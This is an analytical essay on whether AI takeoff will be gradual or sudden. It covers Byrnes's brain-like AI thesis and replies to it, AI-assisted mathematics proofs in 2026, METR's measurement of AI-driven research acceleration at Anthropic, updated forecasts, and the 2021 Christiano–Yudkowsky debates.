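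LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, at his own company, AMI Labs. In October 2026 he was still dismissing fears of human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He is in the first column because he told the interviewer Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would come through gradual progress over at least a decade, and that nobody would discover a secret and switch it on.

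Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, fits both rows of the first column. In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, he writes that he has no strong view on whether language models will reach superintelligence. He expects a takeoff of about six months to a few years, for reasons that mostly do not depend on whether they will. Byrnes says he disagrees with most other safety researchers mainly because they expect language models to reach superintelligence and he doesn't.

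### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning exists, and that AI researchers have not found it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells, and nobody knows how it works. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, so the algorithm can't be extremely complicated. Yet with this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, which their ancestors never needed on the savannah.

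Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human writing. Imitation makes them capable quickly, but it is unclear how they would get far beyond what people already know. A person who hears something puzzling says "huh?" and tries to understand it, while a language model learns to produce the same words in the same context. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language together without a grammatical language to copy. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

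He expects brain-like AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. He bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay.

Byrnes's most important claim about takeoff is that the path from unimpressive to superhuman AI is short. He estimates that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, while *AI 2027* assumes millions. He thinks that because brain-like AI can't simply copy human abilities, its developers will have solved nearly all the hard problems by the time it does useful intellectual work that language models cannot. They could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies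 and combine what the copies learn. Byrnes estimates that getting from those first results to superintelligence will take two years or less, and does not rule out a single training run that does it within a week.

This takeoff does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes explains why with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

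Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. *AI 2027* forecasts that improvement will get harder, but that effort will grow even faster because AI systems will supply it. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once somebody has the right algorithm, so an ordinary research team would be enough to make it.

Byrnes thinks the new AI would probably have no customers before it became superintelligent, so the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expects beforehand would not happen. Tens of thousands of people or groups could train the AI, and governments could not stop them by watching the largest data centres. Byrnes thinks all this is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he has little confidence in the dates.

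He has not changed his mind about the main argument since. In an early 2026 interview, Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he accepted that coding agents had become impressive, though he had not installed one himself. He still expected a different branch of AI research to become more important. In July 2026 he added a note to his essay, repeating his view that brain-like AI would not need a long series of small improvements.

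### Replies to Byrnes

Greenblatt's main reply is that somebody will build a weaker version first. He expects that more than a year before a gaming card is enough to train a superintelligence, a company will use a far larger cluster to train a less efficient system that automates much of AI research. Developers may also combine the new method with language models, in which case its gains would partly merge into existing trends.

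Byrnes's own figures support this reply. The largest language models of 2022 took roughly $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ operations to train, and the version he imagines would take a thousandth of that, or $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$. The largest training runs now use about $10^{26}$, so a company that knew the basic method could train a version at least 10,000 times less efficient than his. Byrnes answers that researchers will probably make the method efficient early, while it still seems irrelevant to AGI. That is possible if they work on small demonstrations that no large company cares about.

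Greenblatt also denies that a simple algorithm must be quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to develop it. Byrnes asks what could slow progress once the new AI is clearly on the way to AGI, since any easy source of improvement would already be in use. Greenblatt answers that the first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, and that improving its efficiency would take time.

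Byrnes and Greenblatt also interpret the history of game-playing programs differently. Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to become far better than any human. Greenblatt estimates that the second stage took 30 to 300 times as much computing power as the first. He measures skill in standard deviations above the median human player, placing a skilled player at 2 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 around the level of top humans. At that rate, going from 2 to 7.5 would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

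Byrnes replied that older Go programs correspond to today's language models and AlphaGo to the new AI. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests language models will do a large share of human work before the new AI beats the best people, and that the new AI will need huge amounts of computing power and a year or two to do so. This is very different from a scenario in which the new AI needs only one graphics card and emerges in a world much like today's.

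Another commenter argued that the brain must consist of many innovations that were useful separately, because evolution works in small steps. Someone replied by comparing the brain to a modern steam engine, which engineers developed gradually from cruder machines. A person who copies a finished engine piece by piece may still find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

Some of the disagreement comes from how Byrnes measures the time to superintelligence. He counts from when the new AI first does impressive things that language models can't do. As language models improve, that point moves closer to superintelligence, so the interval gets shorter even if the new algorithm doesn't change. But the new AI's lead over the best existing systems also gets smaller. The new AI could therefore go from impressive to superhuman quickly with only a modest jump in the capability of the world's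 best AI.

### Learning on the job

Patel's main doubt about current systems concerns continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training. A model's parameters normally don't change after release. The model can use the text in its context, but a new session starts without that information unless somebody saves notes. Patel's example is a video editor, who may need six months to learn a client's tastes and the trade-offs of the job.

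In the interview, Amodei described learning from context as something between human short-term and long-term memory. He thought a country of geniuses in a data center could learn a video editor's job, and noted that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating computers, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year. Mowshowitz bets that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do most of the editor's tasks if it got as much training and feedback as a new employee and kept copious notes. He also doubts that learning inside the model would help much if a new model replaces it every two months.

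GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a 2026 system can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. It scored much higher with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, which suggests that some apparent failures to learn are failures of memory. But these results are limited evidence that it could learn a job, because a game is much shorter than six months of employment and its rules don't depend on a client's taste. A better test would be to leave the same model in one job for months, without retraining, and measure whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

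A solution could greatly affect takeoff, because copies of one model could work in thousands of jobs and pool what they learned. Patel still does not expect a sudden gain. In his December 2025 essay, he predicted that companies would soon release something they call continual learning, but that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He compared this progress to that of learning from context, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and developers have been improving since.

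### Learning from few examples

People learn many skills with much less practice than AI needs. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more data. Researchers call the ability to learn from little data "sample efficiency".

LeCun's comparison between a child and a language model complicates the claim. According to the Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, published by Kiến Thức, he assumes that a large model trains on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words) at about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes of visual information a second, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. By this count the child has had more data than the model, though far less of it is language. LeCun concludes that AI needs a different kind of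 data, while Byrnes concludes that it needs a different learning algorithm. Amodei thinks the puzzle is real but probably doesn't matter, and notes that language models start as blank slates in a way that people do not.

Developers currently make up for poor sample efficiency by producing more data. They have models generate mathematics problems, then keep only those with answers that pass a check. They also build virtual environments for models to practise tasks repeatedly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year. By some guesses, the companies also use 20% of their computing power to generate data.

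Tom Davidson agrees that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn as efficiently as people, but he expects somebody to find them quickly, since human brains show that such efficient learning is possible. He thinks an AI that had mastered research, law and drug discovery in digital environments would have a general way of learning and need little human data to learn physical work.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks much of the necessary data does not exist. Skilled workers have never written down much of what they know, and many of the relevant studies have never been run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the results. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose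 company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts holds the work back. Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

If Reed and Patel are right, AI will improve in one field after another as companies collect the data, and outsiders will be able to watch it happen. A method that learned as efficiently as people do could improve AI in many fields at once, as Byrnes expects. So someone who thinks poor sample efficiency is holding AI back has a reason to expect slow progress now and a possible jump later.

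### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published *Future of AI Research*, a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers under AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi. In an accompanying survey, 76% of the 475 respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum post on the survey, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel found current systems weak at long-term planning and causal reasoning and unable to learn continuously.

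The question behind the 76% figure covered all current approaches, although many people cite the result as a verdict on language models. It asked only about scaling those approaches up, so a respondent could say no and still think that a modest addition, such as better memory, would be enough. It also did not ask how suddenly AGI would arrive, so LeCun and Byrnes could have given the same answer despite disagreeing on that point.

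The respondents were mostly academics, and many had probably not used the strongest systems inside AI companies. People in those companies have seen more, but they also stand to lose money and reputation if the current approach fails. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a December 2025 video discussion in which members of the panel returned to AGI, but the discussion did not include a new poll. The survey's figures therefore predate the systems of 2026, and it would be worth surveying the same people again.

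### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says an internal system showed that smooth fluid motion can develop a singularity (a point where a quantity such as speed grows without limit) in finite time. Whether this can happen is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

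Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the AI's Navier-Stokes proof was technically correct, but said people had been close to a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and that deciding on the prize will take time. *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, from the Israeli newspaper Globes, adds that the proof uses a specially designed external force. Clay's official wording allows such a force, but many mathematicians care more about the case without one.

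On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admitted in a note that he had not yet mastered some of them, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). On the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem without an external force. When Hindustan Times reported on it, nobody outside the team had checked that paper, and the team had not released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

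Outsiders have checked the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, much more thoroughly. Volunteers certified it a day after its release, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separate programs checked the logic. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era", its president said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

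These results count against the idea that imitating human text keeps language models within existing human knowledge. In 2025, Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite large rewards, since nobody had solved it and its proof might still turn out to be elegant. The proof now known is long, though mathematicians may find a shorter one. Byrnes had also predicted that language models would help to find the next kind of AI only as ordinary tools do, like a search engine. Claude did much more than that for Alpöge, so it is now harder to rule out that language models will help to discover the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

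His central claim survives better, because he was mainly talking about long projects without human help, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue. Mathematics has an unusual advantage over such projects. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With $n$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

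If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts is correct is more than 99.99%, and a reliable checker will find the correct ones. But if the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts, it will pass about 100 wrong answers along with about 10 right ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. Checks in business are often worse, and it may take years to learn whether a plan was good. AI research is somewhere between business and tasks with a reliable checker.

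Amodei thinks models trained on tasks with checkable answers often improve at other tasks too. In the interview he said the need for verification was one of his remaining doubts, but that even if skills didn't transfer this way, AI could do everything people can check. Mowshowitz adds that this covers more than it seems to, because many larger jobs consist partly of checkable pieces.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is limited evidence of how well the skill transfers. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is clear. The 166-page manuscript seems correct, yet the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. OpenAI may simply have been in a hurry, since it started the work after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem.

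## Measured acceleration inside an AI company in 2026

Success in mathematics is an uncertain guide to how much AI will speed up its own development. Measuring the speed-up inside an AI company, where it should appear first, is better. METR tried this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

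### What METR measured

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They conducted about 15 staff interviews and saw a lot of internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and spending on AI agents.

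The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement by METR's staff, who disagreed among themselves about how to read the evidence.

METR is confident that Anthropic had not started to expand its training compute faster, which would have been an obvious explanation for the speedup in progress. METR had the company's figures for training compute in many areas. Anthropic could still have been adding compute at its usual pace, but that would not explain why progress sped up. The conclusion covers only training compute, so it does not rule out help from extra staff, better data or more computing power for running AI agents.

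METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the speed-up from AI alone is then roughly

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

This share is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI may therefore be sustaining an acceleration that other causes started.

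People at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. In May, it had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

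### Reasons to doubt the figure

The estimate is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so an unusually slow earlier period would inflate it. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

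Some evidence supports this possibility. Epoch AI's public index, which covers all companies, rose by close to 15 points a year until September 2026. A company that starts behind and catches up can double its own rate of improvement while the industry's best score rises at the same pace as before. The public index also leaves out unreleased models, which could account for part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models.

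The AECI also favours tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. According to METR's summary, the estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Readers cannot weigh most of this for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

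METR says that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but describes herself as a reader of the report, said that the debate most needs far more concrete evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wants the same thing.

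An earlier episode shows why an outside check was still useful. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

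### One jump or a steeper slope

Before the report, the best candidate for a sudden change was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos Preview's gain on the capabilities index into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon. That would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

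The jump appears smaller in Anthropic's own figures. The company fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, and that line rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that came out later, was only one point above it.

If Mythos was a one-off jump and progress then returned to its old rate, Anthropic would have made about 17 months of progress in the year to October 2026, or 1.4 times the old rate. METR estimates 1.9 times, and the low end of its interval is 1.5, so a single jump of that size does not quite account for the data.

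Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, known in the report as Models 2, 3 and 4. When METR included the newest data, the estimate rose to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. The result therefore looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a single jump, though it covers only a year and depends heavily on a few recent models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

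### The AI Futures forecasts

The *AI 2027* forecasters had said for much of the year that progress was slower than in their scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for when coding would be automated from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters' August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly earlier dates.

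Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The group wrote the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

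They also say that AI's contribution to progress is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The earlier figure of 75% put the world behind the scenario, but the two are compatible because the earlier figure was about how far benchmarks and other quantities had moved since the scenario came out, while the new one is about how much AI speeds up research today.

Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like this at about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. If the chance had been 20% under a rival model, the likelihood ratio would be 5 in the rival's favour, enough to change a forecast a great deal. Someone who expected the acceleration, as Mowshowitz did, has much less to revise. He says the AI companies had been reporting something similar for months, and he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

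### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in November 2026 and defended them in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In the interview, which Mowshowitz summarises, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to advance more slowly than it did.

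Christiano named two large updates from the previous two months: how well AI systems had performed at research in mathematics and computer science, and the evidence from Anthropic and METR. He called the benchmark data very noisy, but gave weight to METR's statement that the private evidence pointed the same way. He also stressed that the measured rate already includes the effects of diminishing returns and compute shortages.

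Doubling the rate of progress would not by itself produce superintelligence within a year. It would give two years of progress in one year, while Christiano thinks the world could get ten. The rest has to come from AI taking over more of the research and speeding it up further. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Christiano said in his lectures that he had no quantitative model or reference class for the risk of an AI takeover, and that any number was a subjective opinion.

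### From mathematics to AI research

Christiano expects AI to automate AI research as it has begun to automate mathematics. Patel makes the argument in more detail in a passage that Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Patel writes that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem "about a month ago", so the passage probably dates from October, before METR's report.

Patel begins with fields where developers can check answers and let a model practise thousands of times. In programming contests and well-defined mathematics problems, models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research is similar, because an experiment shows whether a change to a model works, and because much of the progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas. In 2025 he had doubted that AI would soon learn a job as people do, but this argument requires only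 that AI can practise research.

Patel expects progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. Today's models already work at about ten times human speed, and they can run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works 40. Each automated researcher would therefore do the work of 42 human ones, which he rounds up to about 50.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. Thousands of unreliable attempts at a proof can succeed because each one takes little compute to check. If one research idea in 1,000 is good, but testing each idea takes a training run and the company can do only 100 runs, its chance of finding a good one is about 10%. Smaller experiments take less compute, but they can mislead, as the transformer's modest advantage over older designs at small scale suggests. AI may become very good at choosing which ideas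 to test, but that would require the judgement that researchers call taste, which is harder to practise than proving theorems.

Fifty times as much work also need not bring fifty times as much progress. Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of the returns. Assume that progress rises as a fixed power $\lambda$ of research productivity $P$, so that

$$\text{speed-up} = P^{\lambda}$$

If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, the value of $\lambda$ depends on how much more productive AI has actually made the staff.

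| Real gain in productivity so far | Implied $\lambda$ | Speed-up from a 50-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold, as staff reported | 0.21 | 2.3 |
| 6-fold | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 6.6 |
| 2-fold | 0.77 | 20 |

Someone who believes the staff should therefore expect rather little from further automation, since a 12-fold gain has achieved so little, while someone who thinks they greatly exaggerate should expect much more. This is only an illustration, because $\lambda$ would probably fall as experiments ran short of compute, and new research takes time to show up in a model. But it shows that the most dramatic number in the report is not the best argument for an explosion.

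### Diminishing returns

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September, before the report, that no intelligence explosion was imminent. According to Smith's summary, Naam reasoned that data from OpenAI showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability should produce a smaller increase in speed than the last, and that faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. METR's result counts directly against that last claim, at least for one company, but mostly doesn't affect the others.

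Naam replied in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He used new data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. He thinks the gap exists because benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can grade, while real research is messy. He used little data from Anthropic, because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

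This is compatible with METR's finding, which also concerns well-specified tasks. Progress on such tasks may have doubled while AI's ability to carry out a long project by itself grew slowly. Companies would then keep getting faster with people in charge, but they would need those people for longer than the index suggests.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated. According to Smith, they find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and they estimate from a model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress can speed up even as each step gets more expensive. For example, a company that spends four times as much and progresses twice as fast pays twice as much for each step.

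Christiano is right that a measured speed-up already includes these diminishing returns, but they could matter more later. A company can raise its spending fourfold for a few years and then run out of money or chips. Further growth in research effort would then depend on whether AI had become cheap and capable enough to provide it. The same point follows from the returns-to-research model, and one year of data from one company is too little to estimate that model's main parameter.

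### Smith's objection to the whole question

Smith thinks people spend too much time on whether an explosion is near. He argues that if one is possible, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve that. He also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as the explosion begins.

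He also argues that ordinary progress may be just as dangerous as an intelligence explosion. In three years, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and nobody called that an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields fairly soon even at the present pace. He adds that gradual improvement could still affect the economy suddenly, because businesses tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough.

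The argument about delay assumes that the extra years would achieve little. On the continuity view, they could be valuable because developers would have twice as long to study each intermediate system. If developers can learn nothing about the dangerous systems from the intermediate ones, as the discontinuity view tends to imply, Smith's pessimism is easier to defend. So whether progress is gradual or sudden still matters for the policy he discusses, even if it has little effect on the final level of ability.

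### Earlier dates and the shape of the curve

Most people who changed their forecasts in November changed the dates. The *AI 2027* forecasters already expected research to speed up in stages as AI did more of it, and they now expect those stages sooner. Mowshowitz finds that, except for the timing, Christiano's account is remarkably close to what he might have said in 2016.

Supporters of the continuity view can point out that AI sped up research as an assistant before it could do it alone, as they would expect if weaker versions are useful. The change also appeared on a measured curve. Their opponents can say that the earlier trend implied only half as much progress, and that outsiders learned the true rate because Anthropic chose to invite METR. They can add that a feedback loop may have begun that will end in a real break.

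The finding probably favours the continuity view slightly, because Christiano's argument implied that AI would provide useful help well before full automation, while Yudkowsky's view allowed for such help but did not require it. The finding has even less bearing on the view of Byrnes, who expects the decisive system to use a different learning algorithm.

Christiano's new forecast is hard to reconcile with the four-year doubling of world output that he predicted in 2018. At growth of about 3% a year, output would have risen by only 13% in the four years before a superintelligence arrived in late 2027. His prediction could still come true if factories, power stations and supply chains took several years to respond. If they responded quickly, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, even though people had warning from the measurements. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance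 in 2018, so even that outcome would be consistent with his earlier view of the shape of takeoff.

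## What happens when the two sides argue at length

Long arguments, like METR's report, have done little to change people's views on whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff on the chat service Discord on 14 September 2021, and again on 20 and 21 September, when Ajeya Cotra joined them. Both men were well informed, but the transcripts show them trying for hours to find something to bet on and mostly failing.

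### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky repeatedly said that events such as AlphaGo's victory had surprised people like Christiano. In the second transcript (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021), Christiano responded by offering to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky liked, including benchmark scores, wages and the economic value of language models.

Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would usually make the same forecast, because both would extend the trend, as would any superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). He expected more trends to break upwards than Christiano did, but couldn't say which ones. Cotra suggested betting on several benchmarks at once.

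Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on the terms of a bet of that kind, but it could have been informative. Suppose each of 20 benchmarks has a 5% chance of breaking sharply upwards within a year on Christiano's view and a 15% chance on Yudkowsky's. The chance of three or more breaks is then about 8% on the first view and 60% on the second. That result would favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of nearly eight, though by less if one new model caused all the breaks.

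Yudkowsky and Christiano had already tried to base a bet on economic growth on 14 September. They agreed that if AI raised world growth to 10% in a year, this would look much more like Christiano's forecast. But if Yudkowsky was right, the bet would settle in his favour only when the world ended. They looked for an earlier sign that would count for him and found none that night.

Other proposals failed because both men expected the same thing. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. Christiano also expected this to happen faster than it had in chess, in years rather than decades. They then considered an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person. Yudkowsky did not expect one before the end of the world, and Christiano did not expect one before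 world output had doubled within a four-year period. Neither expected such an AI in ordinary times, so waiting for one would not help decide between their views.

They came closest to a number when they discussed spending. Yudkowsky said that single AGI projects costing more than $50 billion would be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that Christiano's view might predict spending of $10 trillion about 20 times as strongly as his own. A likelihood ratio of 20 would move a neutral observer from 50% to 95%. Christiano named some observations that would favour Yudkowsky, such as AI that looks very smart but adds little value, but he thought all of them would be hard to define. (They did later agree on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

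### Predictions the other side could not state

Christiano's main prediction in the first conversation was that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow program helped design a chip that let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field moved twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors. Christiano explained that he meant the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks it had. Yudkowsky said he knew he was not describing Christiano's view, but didn't know what that view was or what it predicted.

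Five years later, METR measured something close to this at Anthropic, so the prediction was not meaningless. Yudkowsky's doubts also persist, because people still argue about whether an index of well-specified tasks measures AI progress as a whole.

Christiano had misunderstood Yudkowsky as well. He assumed that someone who expects an AI to become world-ending without warning should also expect AI products to go from worthless to hugely profitable just as suddenly. He learned that evening that Yudkowsky expected no such products, because regulation and slow institutions would keep AI's income low. Christiano called this his main update from the conversation. Yudkowsky's expectation also made the disagreement harder to test, since income was the best general measure they had of whether an AI mattered.

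A week later they tried to define a large innovation. Yudkowsky thought that a successor to GPT-3 would need a big change in architecture to really understand things. Christiano thought that more layers and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. He described several possible changes, and Yudkowsky rated each as large or small. By those ratings, AI researchers were already making more than one large change a year, so Christiano concluded that they did not disagree about how often large changes happen.

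Later events fit both descriptions. Developers kept the transformer and added the training that produced reasoning models such as o1. Christiano could call that a new training objective, and Yudkowsky could call it a change that lets the model do a different kind of thing. They would have needed to agree beforehand on which changes would support each side's view.

### The same animals on both sides

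Cotra and Yudkowsky's argument about brains shows that agreeing on the facts can help very little. Cotra asked how Yudkowsky's forecast would change if the step from chimpanzees to humans had been mostly a matter of brain size. He said it would change a good deal, but that the idea was implausible. An elephant's brain is three to four times as heavy as a human's, and a large animal needs a smaller share of its energy to enlarge its brain. If size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first.

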